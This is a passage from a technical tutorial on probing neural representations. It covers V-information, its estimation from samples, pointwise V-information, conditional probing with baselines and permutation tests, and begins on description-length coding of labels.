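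If we add the product of $B$'s two inputs as a third feature, the bit comes back, because

$$Y = b_1 + b_2 - 2\,b_1 b_2.$$

We could also leave $B$ unchanged and allow probes that multiply their inputs. The two changes have the same effect, so how accessible a label is from a representation always depends on both the representation and the family of probes.

For the same reason, zero V-information for one family is not evidence that a representation contains no information about the label. Xu and colleagues found an example in fair representation learning, where a network learns features meant to keep an adversary from predicting a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. On three standard datasets, the family of adversaries used in training usually could not predict the attribute from the features, but other neural-network families could extract more information about it.

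In another experiment, Xu and colleagues used 20-frame videos of two moving handwritten digits. When the motion is deterministic, every pair of frames has the same mutual information, so mutual information doesn't reveal their order. With an image-prediction network as the family, V-information tended to be higher for frames closer together in time, and an algorithm using it recovered the order of frames less than nine steps apart. The values were irregular, which Xu and colleagues attributed to overfitting.

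### Direction and special cases

V-information depends on direction, which is why its notation includes an arrow. In the two-bit example, the linear family gets 0 bits about $Y$ from $B$. In the other direction, a linear logistic probe given $Y$ gains a full bit about which of the four values $B$ takes, because $Y = 0$ leaves only (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the probe can learn separate probabilities for each value of $Y$. Xu and colleagues make the same point with one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. If $\mathcal V$ contains everything computable in polynomial time, an input provides far more V-information about the function's output than the output does about the input.

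If $\mathcal V$ is unrestricted, the best predictor outputs the true probabilities $p(Y \mid R)$, so the KL divergence in its loss is zero and V-information equals mutual information.

A linear family with Gaussian predictions gives a form of $R^2$, the share of a quantity's variance that a regression explains. Suppose $Y$ is a number, such as a word's depth in a grammatical tree, and each predictor outputs a normal distribution with variance ½ whose mean is a linear function of the vector. The negative log density in nats is then the squared error plus a constant. Without the vector the lowest expected squared error is the variance of $Y$, and with the vector it is the part of the variance that the regression leaves unexplained. So

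$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to Y) = \operatorname{Var}(Y) - \min_{\text{linear } \phi} \mathbb{E}\left[(Y - \phi(R))^2\right] = R^2 \cdot \operatorname{Var}(Y) \text{ nats}.$$

*When Does Text Inform?* (2026) uses this case, with a regression on text embeddings, to measure how much text helps to forecast a time series. It equates V-information with $R^2$, which is correct only when $Y$ has variance 1.

V-information can exceed mutual information when the family is a poor match for the label. If $Y$ and $R$ are jointly normal with a coefficient of determination $R^2 = 0.5$, their mutual information is 0.35 nats, whatever the units of $Y$. If $Y$ has variance 10, the formula gives a V-information of 5 nats. Every prediction in the family has variance ½, so the loss without the vector is far above the true entropy, and V-information includes the reduction in that excess as well. Values of V-information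 for numerical targets are therefore comparable only when the targets have the same scale.

### Estimating it from samples

In practice the averages have to come from $N$ labelled examples. Xu and colleagues define an empirical version, $\hat I_{\mathcal V}$, which fits the best constant prediction and the best probe to the same sample and subtracts their training losses. If every predictor in the family keeps its log probabilities between $-B$ and $B$ (here $B$ is a number, not the representation above), their main theorem states that with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$

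$$\left|I_{\mathcal V} - \hat I_{\mathcal V}\right| \le 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{G}_{\mathcal V}) + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The term with $B$ accounts for the randomness of the sample. Replacing one example changes an average loss by at most $2B/N$, so the average is rarely far from its expected value.

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$ covers the fact that training picks the predictor that suits the sample. To compute it, give each example a random sign $\sigma_i$, +1 or −1, and look for the predictor whose log probabilities line up best with those signs:

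$$\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{G}_{\mathcal V}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{f \in \mathcal V} \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma_i \log f[r_i](y_i)\right|\right],$$

where $\mathcal{G}_{\mathcal V}$ is the set of functions $\log f[r](y)$ for $f$ in $\mathcal V$. The signs are pure noise, so a high value means that the family can fit noise, and a low training loss is then weak evidence of a low true loss. For families of bounded complexity the term typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The total error then does too, and halving it takes about four times as many labels.

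The bound guarantees convergence at a known rate, but it is a loose error bar. Suppose no predictor gives any label a probability below 0.7%, which makes $B$ about 5 nats. At 95% confidence, the $B$ term alone is 0.27 nats for 10,000 examples. It would be 0.028 nats for the 950,028 tagged words in the ELMo experiments if those words were independent draws, but words from the same sentence are not independent.

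For linear Gaussian predictors with limited weights, Xu and colleagues derive a bound that depends on the maximum length of the vectors but not explicitly on their number of dimensions. The number of dimensions still matters indirectly, because vectors with more coordinates of the same size are longer.

The theorem has two conditions that ordinary probing does not automatically meet. The first is a finite $B$. An unrestricted logistic probe can push its probabilities arbitrarily close to 0 and 1, as it did on $A$, so no finite $B$ exists until the experimenter caps the weights. The second is that training finds the exact minimum over the family. It usually can for logistic regression, but Zhang and colleagues note that for neural networks, training is not guaranteed to find the best member of $\mathcal V$.

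Most experiments use held-out data where the theorem uses training losses. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, train one model with the input and one with an empty input, then compare their average log losses on new examples. The choice matters because the two estimates err in opposite directions. A training loss flatters the fitted probe, so it tends to make the V-information look too high. On held-out data the fitted probe cannot beat the family's best on average, and the estimate tends to be too low. (The model without input usually has little effect on either, since it only has to learn the label proportions.)

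A held-out estimate can also be negative, as it was for the probe on vision-language models. This happens when the fitted probe does worse than a constant prediction. The true quantity cannot be negative because the family includes constant predictions. Zhang and colleagues allow for small estimation errors by treating any value under 0.01 bits as zero.

Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on SNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. By the tenth pass through the training data, the estimated V-information was at its lowest, while accuracy had dropped only slightly from its peak. The models had begun assigning lower probability to the correct answers long before they started to get them wrong. A drop in held-out V-information is therefore an early sign of overfitting, but an estimate from an overfitted model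 is a poor guide to the family's best predictor.

They also checked whether they had enough data by training BERT on growing fractions of SNLI. With 80% of the examples, the estimate was on average the same as with all of them. A plateau like this suggests that more labels would not help much, though it doesn't prove that the estimate would stay the same with more data.

### What it omits: the number of labels

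$N$ appears in the estimation bound but not in the definition of V-information. The definition treats the best predictor as known, so it does not count the labels needed to find that predictor. If the final loss in the earlier learning-curve example is the lowest the family can achieve, both representations have 0.90 bits of V-information, although the probe on one needed 500 times as many labels to reach that loss.

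For example, suppose a representation has $d$ coordinates, each set to +1 or −1 independently and at random. The label is 1 with probability 0.9 if the first coordinate is +1, and with probability 0.1 if it is −1. The other coordinates are noise. The best logistic regression probe puts a weight of about 2.2 on the first coordinate and zero on the rest, which leaves a loss of 0.469 bits. The V-information is therefore 0.531 bits, or 0.368 nats, whether $d$ is 10 or 1,000.

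A fitted probe does not know which coordinates are noise. In any finite sample, each of them correlates slightly with the label by chance and gets a small weight that hurts on new examples. The standard large-sample result, which Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019) restate in *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation*, puts the average excess over the best loss at

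$$\mathbb{E}[\text{excess loss}] \approx \frac{d}{2N} \text{ nats}.$$

It follows from two approximations. With many examples, the fitted weights $\hat\theta$ scatter around the best weights $\theta^*$ in a normal distribution with covariance $I^{-1}/N$, where $I$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Close to the minimum, the excess loss is $\tfrac12(\hat\theta - \theta^*)^\top I\,(\hat\theta - \theta^*)$. If we choose axes along which $I$ is the identity matrix, each weight has variance $1/N$ and adds $1/(2N)$ nats, and there are $d$ of them. (Strictly, the constant term adds one to $d$.)

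The probe on 10 coordinates needs about 500 labels to get within 0.01 nats of the best loss, and the probe on 1,000 coordinates needs about 50,000. V-information cannot distinguish the two representations despite this hundredfold difference.

The approximation holds under these conditions:

- The examples are independent draws, and $N$ is large compared with $d$.
- The experimenter fits the weights by maximum likelihood, with no penalty on their size.
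- The true label probabilities belong to the logistic family, as they do here.
- No coordinate duplicates a combination of the others, so that $I$ has an inverse.
- No plane separates the two labels in the training sample.

The last condition can fail. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, explain that if a plane separates the training labels, larger weights always fit the sample better, so no best weights exist. With 500 labels and 1,000 coordinates, such a plane almost always exists, and the formula's answer of 1 nat is meaningless. When $d$ is a fixed fraction of $N$, the data are almost always separable if that fraction is above a threshold and almost never if it is below. The threshold depends on how strongly the vector predicts the label. Even when $N$ is much larger than $d$, there is a tiny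 chance that the sample is separable, so the average in the formula has to exclude such samples.

Chardon and colleagues also give the distribution of the excess loss for a single training run. The excess loss times $2N$ approaches a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, which has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. With 10 coordinates and 500 labels, the excess loss therefore has a mean of about 0.01 nats and a standard deviation of about 0.0045. With 1,000 coordinates and 50,000 labels, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is a tenth as large.

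If the true probabilities lie outside the family, which is likely for real representations, Mourtada and Gaïffas replace $d$ with an effective dimension,

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \operatorname{tr}\left(H^{-1/2} G H^{-1/2}\right).$$

Here $H$ is the average Hessian of the loss at the best weights, and $G$ is the average outer product of the loss gradient with itself at those weights. They are equal when the model is correct, which makes $d_{\text{eff}}$ equal to $d$. Otherwise $d_{\text{eff}}$ depends on the data and can be far larger than $d$, so the $d/(2N)$ rate is a reference value for real probes, not a prediction.

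The number of labels a probe needs also depends on the learning method. A probe trained with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero would suit this example and could reach the same loss with far fewer labels in 1,000 dimensions. The V-information would not change, because the set of available predictors would be the same.

V-information measures the best that a family of predictors could do, not how well the predictor in use performs. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an example of two systems that each have 1 bit of V-information for the same family, although one classifies without error and the other is wrong half of the time. A measure of how much a probe can extract after training on a given number of labels has to depend on the training sample, as Bayesian mutual information does. V-information is a large-data limit of that measure.

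### Pointwise V-information

V-information is an average over examples, and Ethayarajh and colleagues also keep the value for each one. They call it pointwise V-information, or PVI:

$$\mathrm{PVI}(r \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[r](y),$$

where $g$ is the family's best predictor without the vector and $g'$ is the best with it. It is the number of bits by which seeing the vector lowers the surprisal of the true label.

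Return to the words from the first example, where every $a$-word is a noun and the $b$-words split evenly. If the family contains the true probabilities, the values are:

| Case | Share of words | Surprisal without vector | Surprisal with vector | PVI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$-word, noun | 1/2 | 0.415 | 0 | 0.415 |
| $b$-word, noun | 1/4 | 0.415 | 1 | −0.585 |
| $b$-word, verb | 1/4 | 2 | 1 | 1.000 |

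The average PVI is 0.311 bits, equal to the mutual information computed earlier. The nouns among the $b$-words have negative PVI, even though their labels are correct and the predictor is the best possible, because a noun is less likely given the vector than without it.

Large negative values are more suspicious. Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on whole texts, so their family is larger than a family of probes on frozen vectors, but PVI is calculated the same way. In CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, "Cynthia chewed" had a PVI of −3.5 bits with the label "ungrammatical", a label they consider mistaken. In SNLI, one of the lowest values, −7.9 bits, belonged to a pair whose second sentence is labelled as following from the first, although a woman is laughing in the first and not laughing in the second. But only some of the ten hardest examples in either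 dataset looked mislabelled, so PVI is better for deciding which labels to check than for correcting them.

PVI values also correlate less across models when there is less usable information to extract. The correlation between models was above 0.80 for SNLI but between 0.40 and 0.65 for CoLA, which contains less usable information for BERT. When one model was trained on SNLI with different random seeds, the correlation between seeds was above 0.85.

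Averaging PVI over parts of a dataset can show what a model relies on. BERT's average PVI for each of the three SNLI labels was between 1.06 and 1.31 bits, and shuffling the words lowered each average by less than 0.1 bits. With only the second sentence of each pair, the averages were still between 0.55 and 0.59 bits, although the label is supposed to depend on both sentences. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that such an average is not the V-information of the subset, because the models were trained on the full dataset. If every example in the subset has the same label, its V-information is zero because there is no uncertainty to remove.

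Very different things can be compared in bits, but the comparison may not be sound. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, use PVI to ask whether sellers on Etsy's marketplace have adapted their listings to AI agents. They had one language model select products and fine-tuned another to predict those selections, with and without the listing text. After the release of ChatGPT, the text contained 0.143 bits more usable information about the selections. The estimate relies on separate models for the two periods, and Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge that they have to assume each model reached the best its family can do. If one model trained better than the other, that would also produce a difference in bits.

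### Comparing representations

Researchers often want to know whether two networks, or two layers, represent their inputs in the same way. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) argue that the answer depends on which transformations are allowed between the two representations.

Their score for how well a representation $R_1$ reproduces another, $R_2$, is the share of $R_2$'s variance that the best map in $\mathcal V$ can predict:

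$$S_{\mathcal V}(R_1 \to R_2) = 1 - \frac{\min_{\psi \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\,\|R_2 - \psi(R_1)\|^2}{\operatorname{Var}(R_2)}.$$

They compute it in both directions and keep the lower value, so that a representation doesn't count as similar to a poorer one just because it contains the poorer one's information.

For the two-bit representations, the score is 0.5 with linear maps. A linear map can copy $K$ from $A$ to $B$, which accounts for half of the variance, but it cannot compute the xor. The score from $B$ to $A$ is also 0.5. If the maps can multiply inputs, the score is 1. In general, enlarging the family of maps never lowers the score.

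Almudévar and Ortega derive the score from the information that the network's input adds about $R_2$ once $R_1$ is known, a conditional form of V-information. They drop the loss of predicting $R_2$ from the input and $R_1$ together, because a deterministic network's input determines its output. This step is questionable because the loss is zero only if $\mathcal V$ can carry out the network's computation, which linear maps cannot. The score is still a sensible measure of reconstruction, but for small families it isn't quite the conditional V-information it is derived from.

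The experiments compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. As predicted, similarity rose as the set of allowed maps widened from rotations and reflections to the same maps with rescaling, and then to all linear maps with a constant. These scores also help interpret some older similarity measures that involve no explicit map. Across layers of fully connected networks, centred kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compare the relations between examples in each representation, closely tracked the score for rotations with rescaling ($R^2$ of 0.94 and 0.91). Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which first discards the directions with the least variance, tracked it less well (0.65).

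Almudévar and Ortega also tested whether two representations support the same predictions. They trained a small map, called a stitcher, from a layer of one network to a layer of another, then used the rest of the second network to finish the classification. Stitching almost always worked between layers with high similarity scores. It also worked for many pairs with low scores, since a classifier needs only the information relevant to its labels. Stitching often succeeded in one direction and failed in the other, so success in one direction doesn't show that two layers are equivalent.

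The experiments cover only supervised image models, none of them transformers, and stitch only networks of the same type. Like V-information, the scores also don't account for how many examples it takes to learn a map, so two layers can be equally similar to a third even if learning the map from one takes a hundred times as many examples as from the other.

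## Measuring what a representation adds to a baseline

Researchers often train one probe on the representation and another on a simpler baseline, such as word vectors that ignore context, and subtract one score from the other. Pimentel and colleagues estimated BERT's gain over fastText this way. The difference shows which input predicts the label better, but not how much the representation adds to the baseline. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) measure that addition in *Conditional probing* by giving both probes the baseline and only one of them the representation.

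### Joining the baseline and the representation

Conditional probing trains one probe on the baseline $B$ and another on $B$ and the representation $R$ joined into one vector. The result is the first probe's held-out cross-entropy minus the second's.

Take the language with four equally common words, where "office" and "river" are nouns, "eat" is a verb and "love" is a noun half of the time. Let $B$ be the word, and suppose that a layer $R$ records only whether each "love" is a noun or a verb, with one identical vector for all other words. The best possible probes have these losses:

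| Input to the probe | Cross-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.954 |
| Word ($B$) | 0.250 |
| Layer ($R$) | 0.689 |
| Word and layer | 0 |

Three quarters of the words share one vector in $R$, and two thirds of those are nouns, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty for each word that shares the vector and 0.689 bits averaged over all words. Subtracting the losses of the separate probes gives $0.250 - 0.689 = -0.439$ bits, so the layer looks worse than the plain word. Conditional probing gives $0.250 - 0 = 0.250$ bits, because the layer resolves all the uncertainty that the word leaves. The layer scores lower in the separate comparison because it discards the identities of "office", "river" and "eat", although the baseline already provides them.

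Conditional V-information is the same subtraction with the best predictors in the family $\mathcal V$:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B, R).$$

The information that the layer adds to the baseline, $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B, R)$, exceeds the separate difference, $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R)$, by $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B, R)$. This last quantity is what the baseline adds to the layer, which is 0.689 bits in the example.

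Conditional V-information is never negative if the family can ignore either input. Hewitt and colleagues therefore extend optional ignorance to several inputs. For any predictor and any fixed value of $R$, the family must also contain a predictor that always gives the answers the first one gives at that value, whatever $R$ actually is. Linear probes meet this condition. MLPs do too, unless the experimenter freezes a random first layer, which mixes $B$ and $R$ so that later layers cannot separate them.

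With mutual information, joining the inputs would make no difference for a control function, since a control function is computed from $R$ and adds no information to it. Joining them can matter when the probe comes from a limited family. For example, a linear probe may fail to recover the word from a deep layer even if an exact inverse exists.

### What changed for deeper layers

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes on ELMo and on RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT with twelve layers. The baseline was each model's embedding layer, whose vectors do not depend on the surrounding words. The probes predicted coarse and fine part-of-speech tags, dependency labels, named entities (such as people and places) and the sentiment of a sentence. For sentiment, the researchers averaged the word vectors before applying the probe. All the text was English, and the losses come from development sets.

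The gains below, in bits, are calculated from their losses for RoBERTa. The "separate" gains compare a probe on the layer with a probe on the baseline, and the "joined" gains come from conditional probing.

| Property | Separate, layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Joined, layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.219 | 0.207 | 0.175 | 0.226 | 0.227 | 0.219 |
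| Dependency labels | 0.841 | 0.835 | 0.722 | 0.873 | 0.868 | 0.784 |
| Named entities | 0.224 | 0.223 | 0.200 | 0.227 | 0.220 | 0.206 |
| Sentiment | 0.098 | 0.176 | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.177 | 0.076 |

On parts of speech, the gain appears to fall by a fifth between layers 4 and 12 in the separate comparison, but it falls by only 0.007 bits out of 0.226 in the joined comparison. The results differ because adding the word vectors to layer 12 lowers the probe's loss from 0.161 to 0.116 bits, while adding them to layer 4 lowers it only from 0.117 to 0.109. So most of what becomes harder to read in the deeper layers is information the word vector already supplies. For dependency labels, the decline is smaller in the joined comparison but still present. For named entities and sentiment, the trend across layers is about the same in both comparisons.

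The method also tests Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that ELMo's first layer does better on tags because word identities are easier to read from it. With separate probes, the gain on coarse tags is 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. With joined probes, the gains are 0.22 and 0.20. The gap shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so word identity seems to explain about half of it.

Some losses in the results cannot be true V-entropies, because the joined probe has a higher loss than the probe on the layer alone. The best joined probe cannot do worse, since it could ignore the baseline. For sentiment on layer 4, the joined probe has a loss of 0.549 bits and the probe on the layer alone 0.545. For named entities on layer 8, the losses are 0.171 and 0.168. The estimation errors are therefore at least 0.003 or 0.004 bits, which is small compared with the apparent decline of 0.044 bits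 in part-of-speech information but not compared with the 0.007 bits that remain.

### The cost of a wider input

A joined probe has more weights to fit, and with few labels this can outweigh what $R$ adds. By the earlier approximation, each extra weight costs about $1/(2N)$ nats of held-out loss. If $R$ has $d_R$ coordinates and the label has two values, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured gain}] \approx I_{\mathcal V}(R \to Y \mid B) - \frac{d_R}{2N} \text{ nats},$$

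provided that both probes meet the conditions for that approximation. The cost of fitting $B$ appears in both losses and cancels.

Suppose $R$ has 100 coordinates and adds 0.01 nats. With 2,000 labels, estimation error lowers the measured gain by 0.025 nats on average, so the measured gain averages −0.015 nats. The average is zero with 5,000 labels and 0.009 nats with 50,000. If the task has 17 tags instead of two, each coordinate needs 16 free weights instead of one, and this reduction is sixteen times as large.

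Padding the baseline with zeros gives the two probes inputs of the same width, but it doesn't prevent the extra overfitting that comes from adding $R$. The weights on the coordinates of $R$ can fit noise, which weights on zeros can't do because they have no effect on the predictions.

*Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, an audit from September 2026, measured this in probes that predict whether an image classifier's answer is correct. Here $B$ summarises the classifier's output, such as its confidence, and $R$ describes its routing, meaning how the network directs its computation, for instance between expert subnetworks. Although each routing vector has only 8 to 23 numbers, the joined MLP probe did worse than the baseline probe by 0.007 nats on average on labels for which routing was useless. The audit then created artificial routing signals worth about 0.005 nats, in two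 settings with 5,000 examples each. The subtraction detected the signal in none of 20 repeats in either setting, and the average measured gain was negative.

### A gain without new information

The opposite error also occurs, even with unlimited data, as the audit proves with a small constructed example. Let $B$ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let $R = B^2$. The label $Y$ is 1 with probability 0.731 if $B$ is −1 or 1, and with probability 0.5 if $B$ is 0. Because $R$ is a function of $B$, it contains no information that $B$ lacks.

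A linear logistic probe on $B$ computes a score $aB + c$ and turns it into a probability. The best score is high at both ends and low in the middle, but a straight line can't have that shape. A positive slope raises the probability at 1 and lowers it at −1, where it should be just as high. Since the loss is convex and the two ends are equally common, any slope raises the loss at one end more than it lowers it at the other. The best slope is therefore zero, so the probe always outputs the average probability, 0.654, and its loss is 0.645 nats.

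The joined probe can put a weight of 1 on $R$ and zero on everything else. Its score is then 1 at both ends and 0 in the middle, which gives the true probabilities and a loss of 0.619 nats. The gain of 0.0257 nats is all the information that $B$ has about the label, and the linear family could extract none of it from $B$ itself.

A family that can square its input reaches 0.619 nats from $B$ alone, and the gain from adding $R$ disappears. For the linear family, the conditional V-information is 0.0257 nats, which correctly measures how much easier $R$ makes the prediction for a linear probe. This gain is not new information, because the conditional mutual information is zero.

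$R$ does not have to be an exact copy. If $R$ is $B^2$ plus noise spread evenly between −1 and 1, it still adds no information, yet the gain is 0.0105 nats.

The same effect may contribute to the RoBERTa results. A linear probe on the embedding layer may miss some of the information a word carries about its tag, and later layers could make that information easier for a linear probe to extract, as well as add context. The joined gain of 0.226 bits on parts of speech may therefore come from both. Replacing the embedding with an indicator for each word type would separate the two effects, because a linear probe could then learn separate tag probabilities for each word, though only for words that occur in the training data.

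### Badly trained baselines

To find out how often false gains occur in practice, the audit built a benchmark in which routing adds no information beyond the model's confidence. It kept the real outputs and routing vectors of six vision transformers but redrew the labels "correct" and "incorrect" at random, with probabilities given by a logistic function of the confidence. A logistic probe on the confidence can represent these probabilities exactly, so insufficient expressive power, which caused the gain in the $B^2$ example, cannot cause one here.

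The linear comparison showed no gains in 600 evaluations, while the MLP comparison showed 308. A gain meant that the 95% intervals for both log loss and squared error were above zero. The difference came from the rule for choosing when to stop training. The software kept the version of each probe with the best validation accuracy, but the comparison used log loss. Accuracy does not change when probabilities improve without crossing one half, so selecting by accuracy can keep a probe whose probabilities are still poor.

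The audit confirmed this by training every probe for 100 passes and evaluating it at two points in the same run. Selecting the point by validation accuracy gave pass 18 on average for the baseline probe and pass 37 for the joined one, and 50 of 120 comparisons showed a gain. Selecting it by validation log loss produced no gains and cut the baseline probe's excess over the loss of the true probabilities from 0.026 to 0.0007 nats. In a separately written version of the probe, selecting by accuracy still produced false gains in 80 of 120 comparisons when pure noise replaced the routing vectors.

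### A permutation test for added information

Better training removed the false gains but left a comparison that missed small real ones. For the question of whether $R$ adds any information at all, the audit uses an existing method, the conditional permutation test:

1. Use half of the data to estimate how $R$ is distributed for each value of $B$, without looking at the labels.
2. In the other half, reassign the $R$ vectors among the examples, favouring assignments that are plausible given each example's $B$. Do this 79 times.
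3. Retrain the joined probe on every reassignment, with the same procedure as for the real data.
4. Count how many reassignments give a gain at least as large as the real one, add one, and divide by 80. This is the p-value.

If $R$ adds nothing once $B$ is known, the real assignment is one more plausible assignment, so its gain should not stand out. The penalty from the wider input affects all 80 joined probes alike. Every gain uses the same baseline probe loss, so a badly trained baseline can't produce a low p-value either.

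This test detected the artificial signal of 0.005 nats in 11 of 20 repeats in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other. The subtraction had found nothing in either setting. The test gave one false alarm in 40 repeats without a signal, and 59 in 3,840 evaluations on the benchmark with redrawn labels.

The test's guarantee depends on knowing the true distribution of $R$ given $B$, which the experimenter has to estimate. On the real labels, the test found repeated evidence for routing in 12 of 176 combinations of model family, probe and baseline. Only eight of those 12 results held up under both of two other estimates of the distribution. In a check, doubling the length of the random reassignment procedure changed one of eight decisions. The test also doesn't estimate how much information $R$ adds.

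### Floors and ceilings

A gain in bits or nats also has no fixed scale, because the input may offer little beyond the baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places a probe's score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best score that any predictor could reach from a declared part of the input, and the ceiling is the best score from the whole input. The difference between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

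$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

The scores are usually $R^2$ values.

One case has a floor and a ceiling that Garg could compute exactly. Small transformers read the results of several simulated studies and estimate the effect that all of them measure. Each study comes with a reported effect and a sampling variance. The true effects also vary between studies by a hidden amount, which the model has to infer from how widely the reported effects scatter. The probe's target is the logarithm of the studies' total precision, which depends on both sources of variation. The floor uses the sampling variances alone, and the ceiling uses the reported effects as well. Garg then tested the largest model on data with much larger sampling variances than in training:

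| | Training distribution | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe's score falls by more than a third because noisier studies contain less information about the hidden variation, which lowers the ceiling too. This drop isn't evidence of a worse representation, since the probe recovers about the same share of what remains. Conditional probing with the sampling variances as the baseline would not show this, because its gain drops from 0.58 to 0.31. Dividing that gain by the headroom for linear probes gives 0.95 in both settings.

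Garg concludes that information was lost from the data rather than from the representation. That seems right for this target, though the model's own estimates did get worse. Their error was within 3% of an ideal estimator's on the training distribution but more than twice the ideal estimator's on the shifted data. The ideal estimator is given the hidden variation, so no model could fully close that gap.

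A text-only baseline sometimes matches a probe's score. In earlier work, probes read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with accuracies between 0.94 and 0.98. A classifier that used only short word and character sequences from the conversation reached 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so the probes' accuracy cannot show whether the model represents them. Probes for the truth of statements did better against the baseline. When Garg trained the text classifier on number comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy was 0.49, while the published probes reached 0.97.

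Like any comparison between separate probes, the normalised score can understate what a representation adds to a baseline. Othello-GPT is a transformer trained on the moves of the board game Othello, in which placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs. A floor based on who placed each disc, ignoring flips, predicts the state of a square with an accuracy of 0.80. A linear probe for black, white or empty reaches 0.74, and since the ceiling is 1, its normalised score is −0.30. The negative score doesn't show that the representation lacks information about flips, because a nonlinear probe recovers 45% of the gap between floor and ceiling, and a linear probe recovers 92% if the labels are "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.

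Researchers must also estimate floors and ceilings when they don't know the true distribution. An estimated ceiling tends to be too low, which inflates the share. For the language-model probes, Garg sets the ceiling to 1, which can only lower the share.

### Reading the difference

A positive difference between well-trained probes shows that this family predicts the label better with $R$ than without it. To conclude that $R$ contains information that $B$ lacks, we also need a baseline probe that extracts everything $B$ offers, so that $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) = H(Y \mid B)$. The joined probe's loss can't be lower than $H(Y \mid B, R)$, and therefore

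$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to Y \mid B) \le I(R;Y \mid B).$$

In that case, a gain beyond sampling error is evidence of new information. A linear probe on word-type indicators meets the requirement if it has seen every word often enough, but a linear probe on dense embeddings may not.

A difference of zero means only that these probes did no better with $R$ added. Let $B$ be the random key bit $K$ from the earlier example, and let $R$ be $Y \text{ xor } K$. Together they determine the label, so $R$ adds a full bit of information, but a linear probe gains nothing from joining them. The difference can also be zero because the wider input makes the probe harder to train, which can offset a small benefit from $R$.

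The meaning of a negative difference depends on whether the probes are separate or joined. With separate probes, the difference may be real, meaning that the label is easier to predict from $B$ than from $R$. For example, the layer that recorded only the uses of "love" scored −0.439 bits even though it resolved everything the word left open. With joined probes, the true value cannot be negative, so a negative result must come from the finite test sample or from probes that fall short of the best in their family. Repeating the comparison with more labels helps distinguish these causes. If the extra weights are responsible, the gap between the measured gain and its true value should shrink roughly in proportion to $1/N$.

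## Description length: the cost of learning and transmitting the labels

V-information does not account for the number of labels a probe needs. Voita and Titov include it by treating probing as a compression problem. Their score, the description length, is the number of bits needed to send a dataset's labels to someone who already has the representations.

### The transmission problem

Alice has $N$ representations and their labels. Bob has the same representations in the same order, but no labels, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. Without any learning, she can number the $K$ possible labels and send each representation's label in $\log_2 K$ bits. The ELMo experiments have 950,028 tagged words and 45 tags, so this uniform code takes about 5,200 kbits (thousands of bits).

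If Alice and Bob share a trained probe, she can do much better by giving short codewords to the labels that the probe considers likely. A standard result of information theory guarantees a code that spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on a label with probability $p$, so a label with probability ½ costs 1 bit and a label with probability ⅛ costs 3. (Codewords have whole numbers of bits, but Alice can code the whole sequence together, and then rounding adds at most one bit in total.) The message has length

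$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 p(y_i \mid r_i),$$

which is $N$ times the probe's cross-entropy in bits. Training a probe to lower its loss is therefore the same as training it to compress the labels.

But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the description length has to include the bits he needs to get it. Otherwise Alice could train a huge probe to memorise every label, and the message would shrink to almost nothing. On ELMo's vectors, a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units has about 2.07 million weights. Sending them as ordinary 32-bit numbers would take 66,000 kbits, nearly 13 times the length of the uniform code. Voita and Titov use two methods that need fewer bits, the variational code and the online code.

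Mutual information still limits how short the message can be, since no code can bring its expected length below $N \cdot H(Y \mid R)$. But two representations with the same mutual information can have very different description lengths, because one may need a much more complex probe to get close to that limit.

### The variational code

In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights only as precisely as the labels require. She and Bob agree in advance on a prior $\alpha$, which is a probability distribution over the weights $\theta$. Alice then fits another distribution, $\beta$, which is narrow for weights whose exact value matters and wide for the others. The codelength in bits is

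$$L^{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\left[L_\theta\right],$$

where $L_\theta$ is the length of the label message, as given above, for a probe with weights $\theta$.

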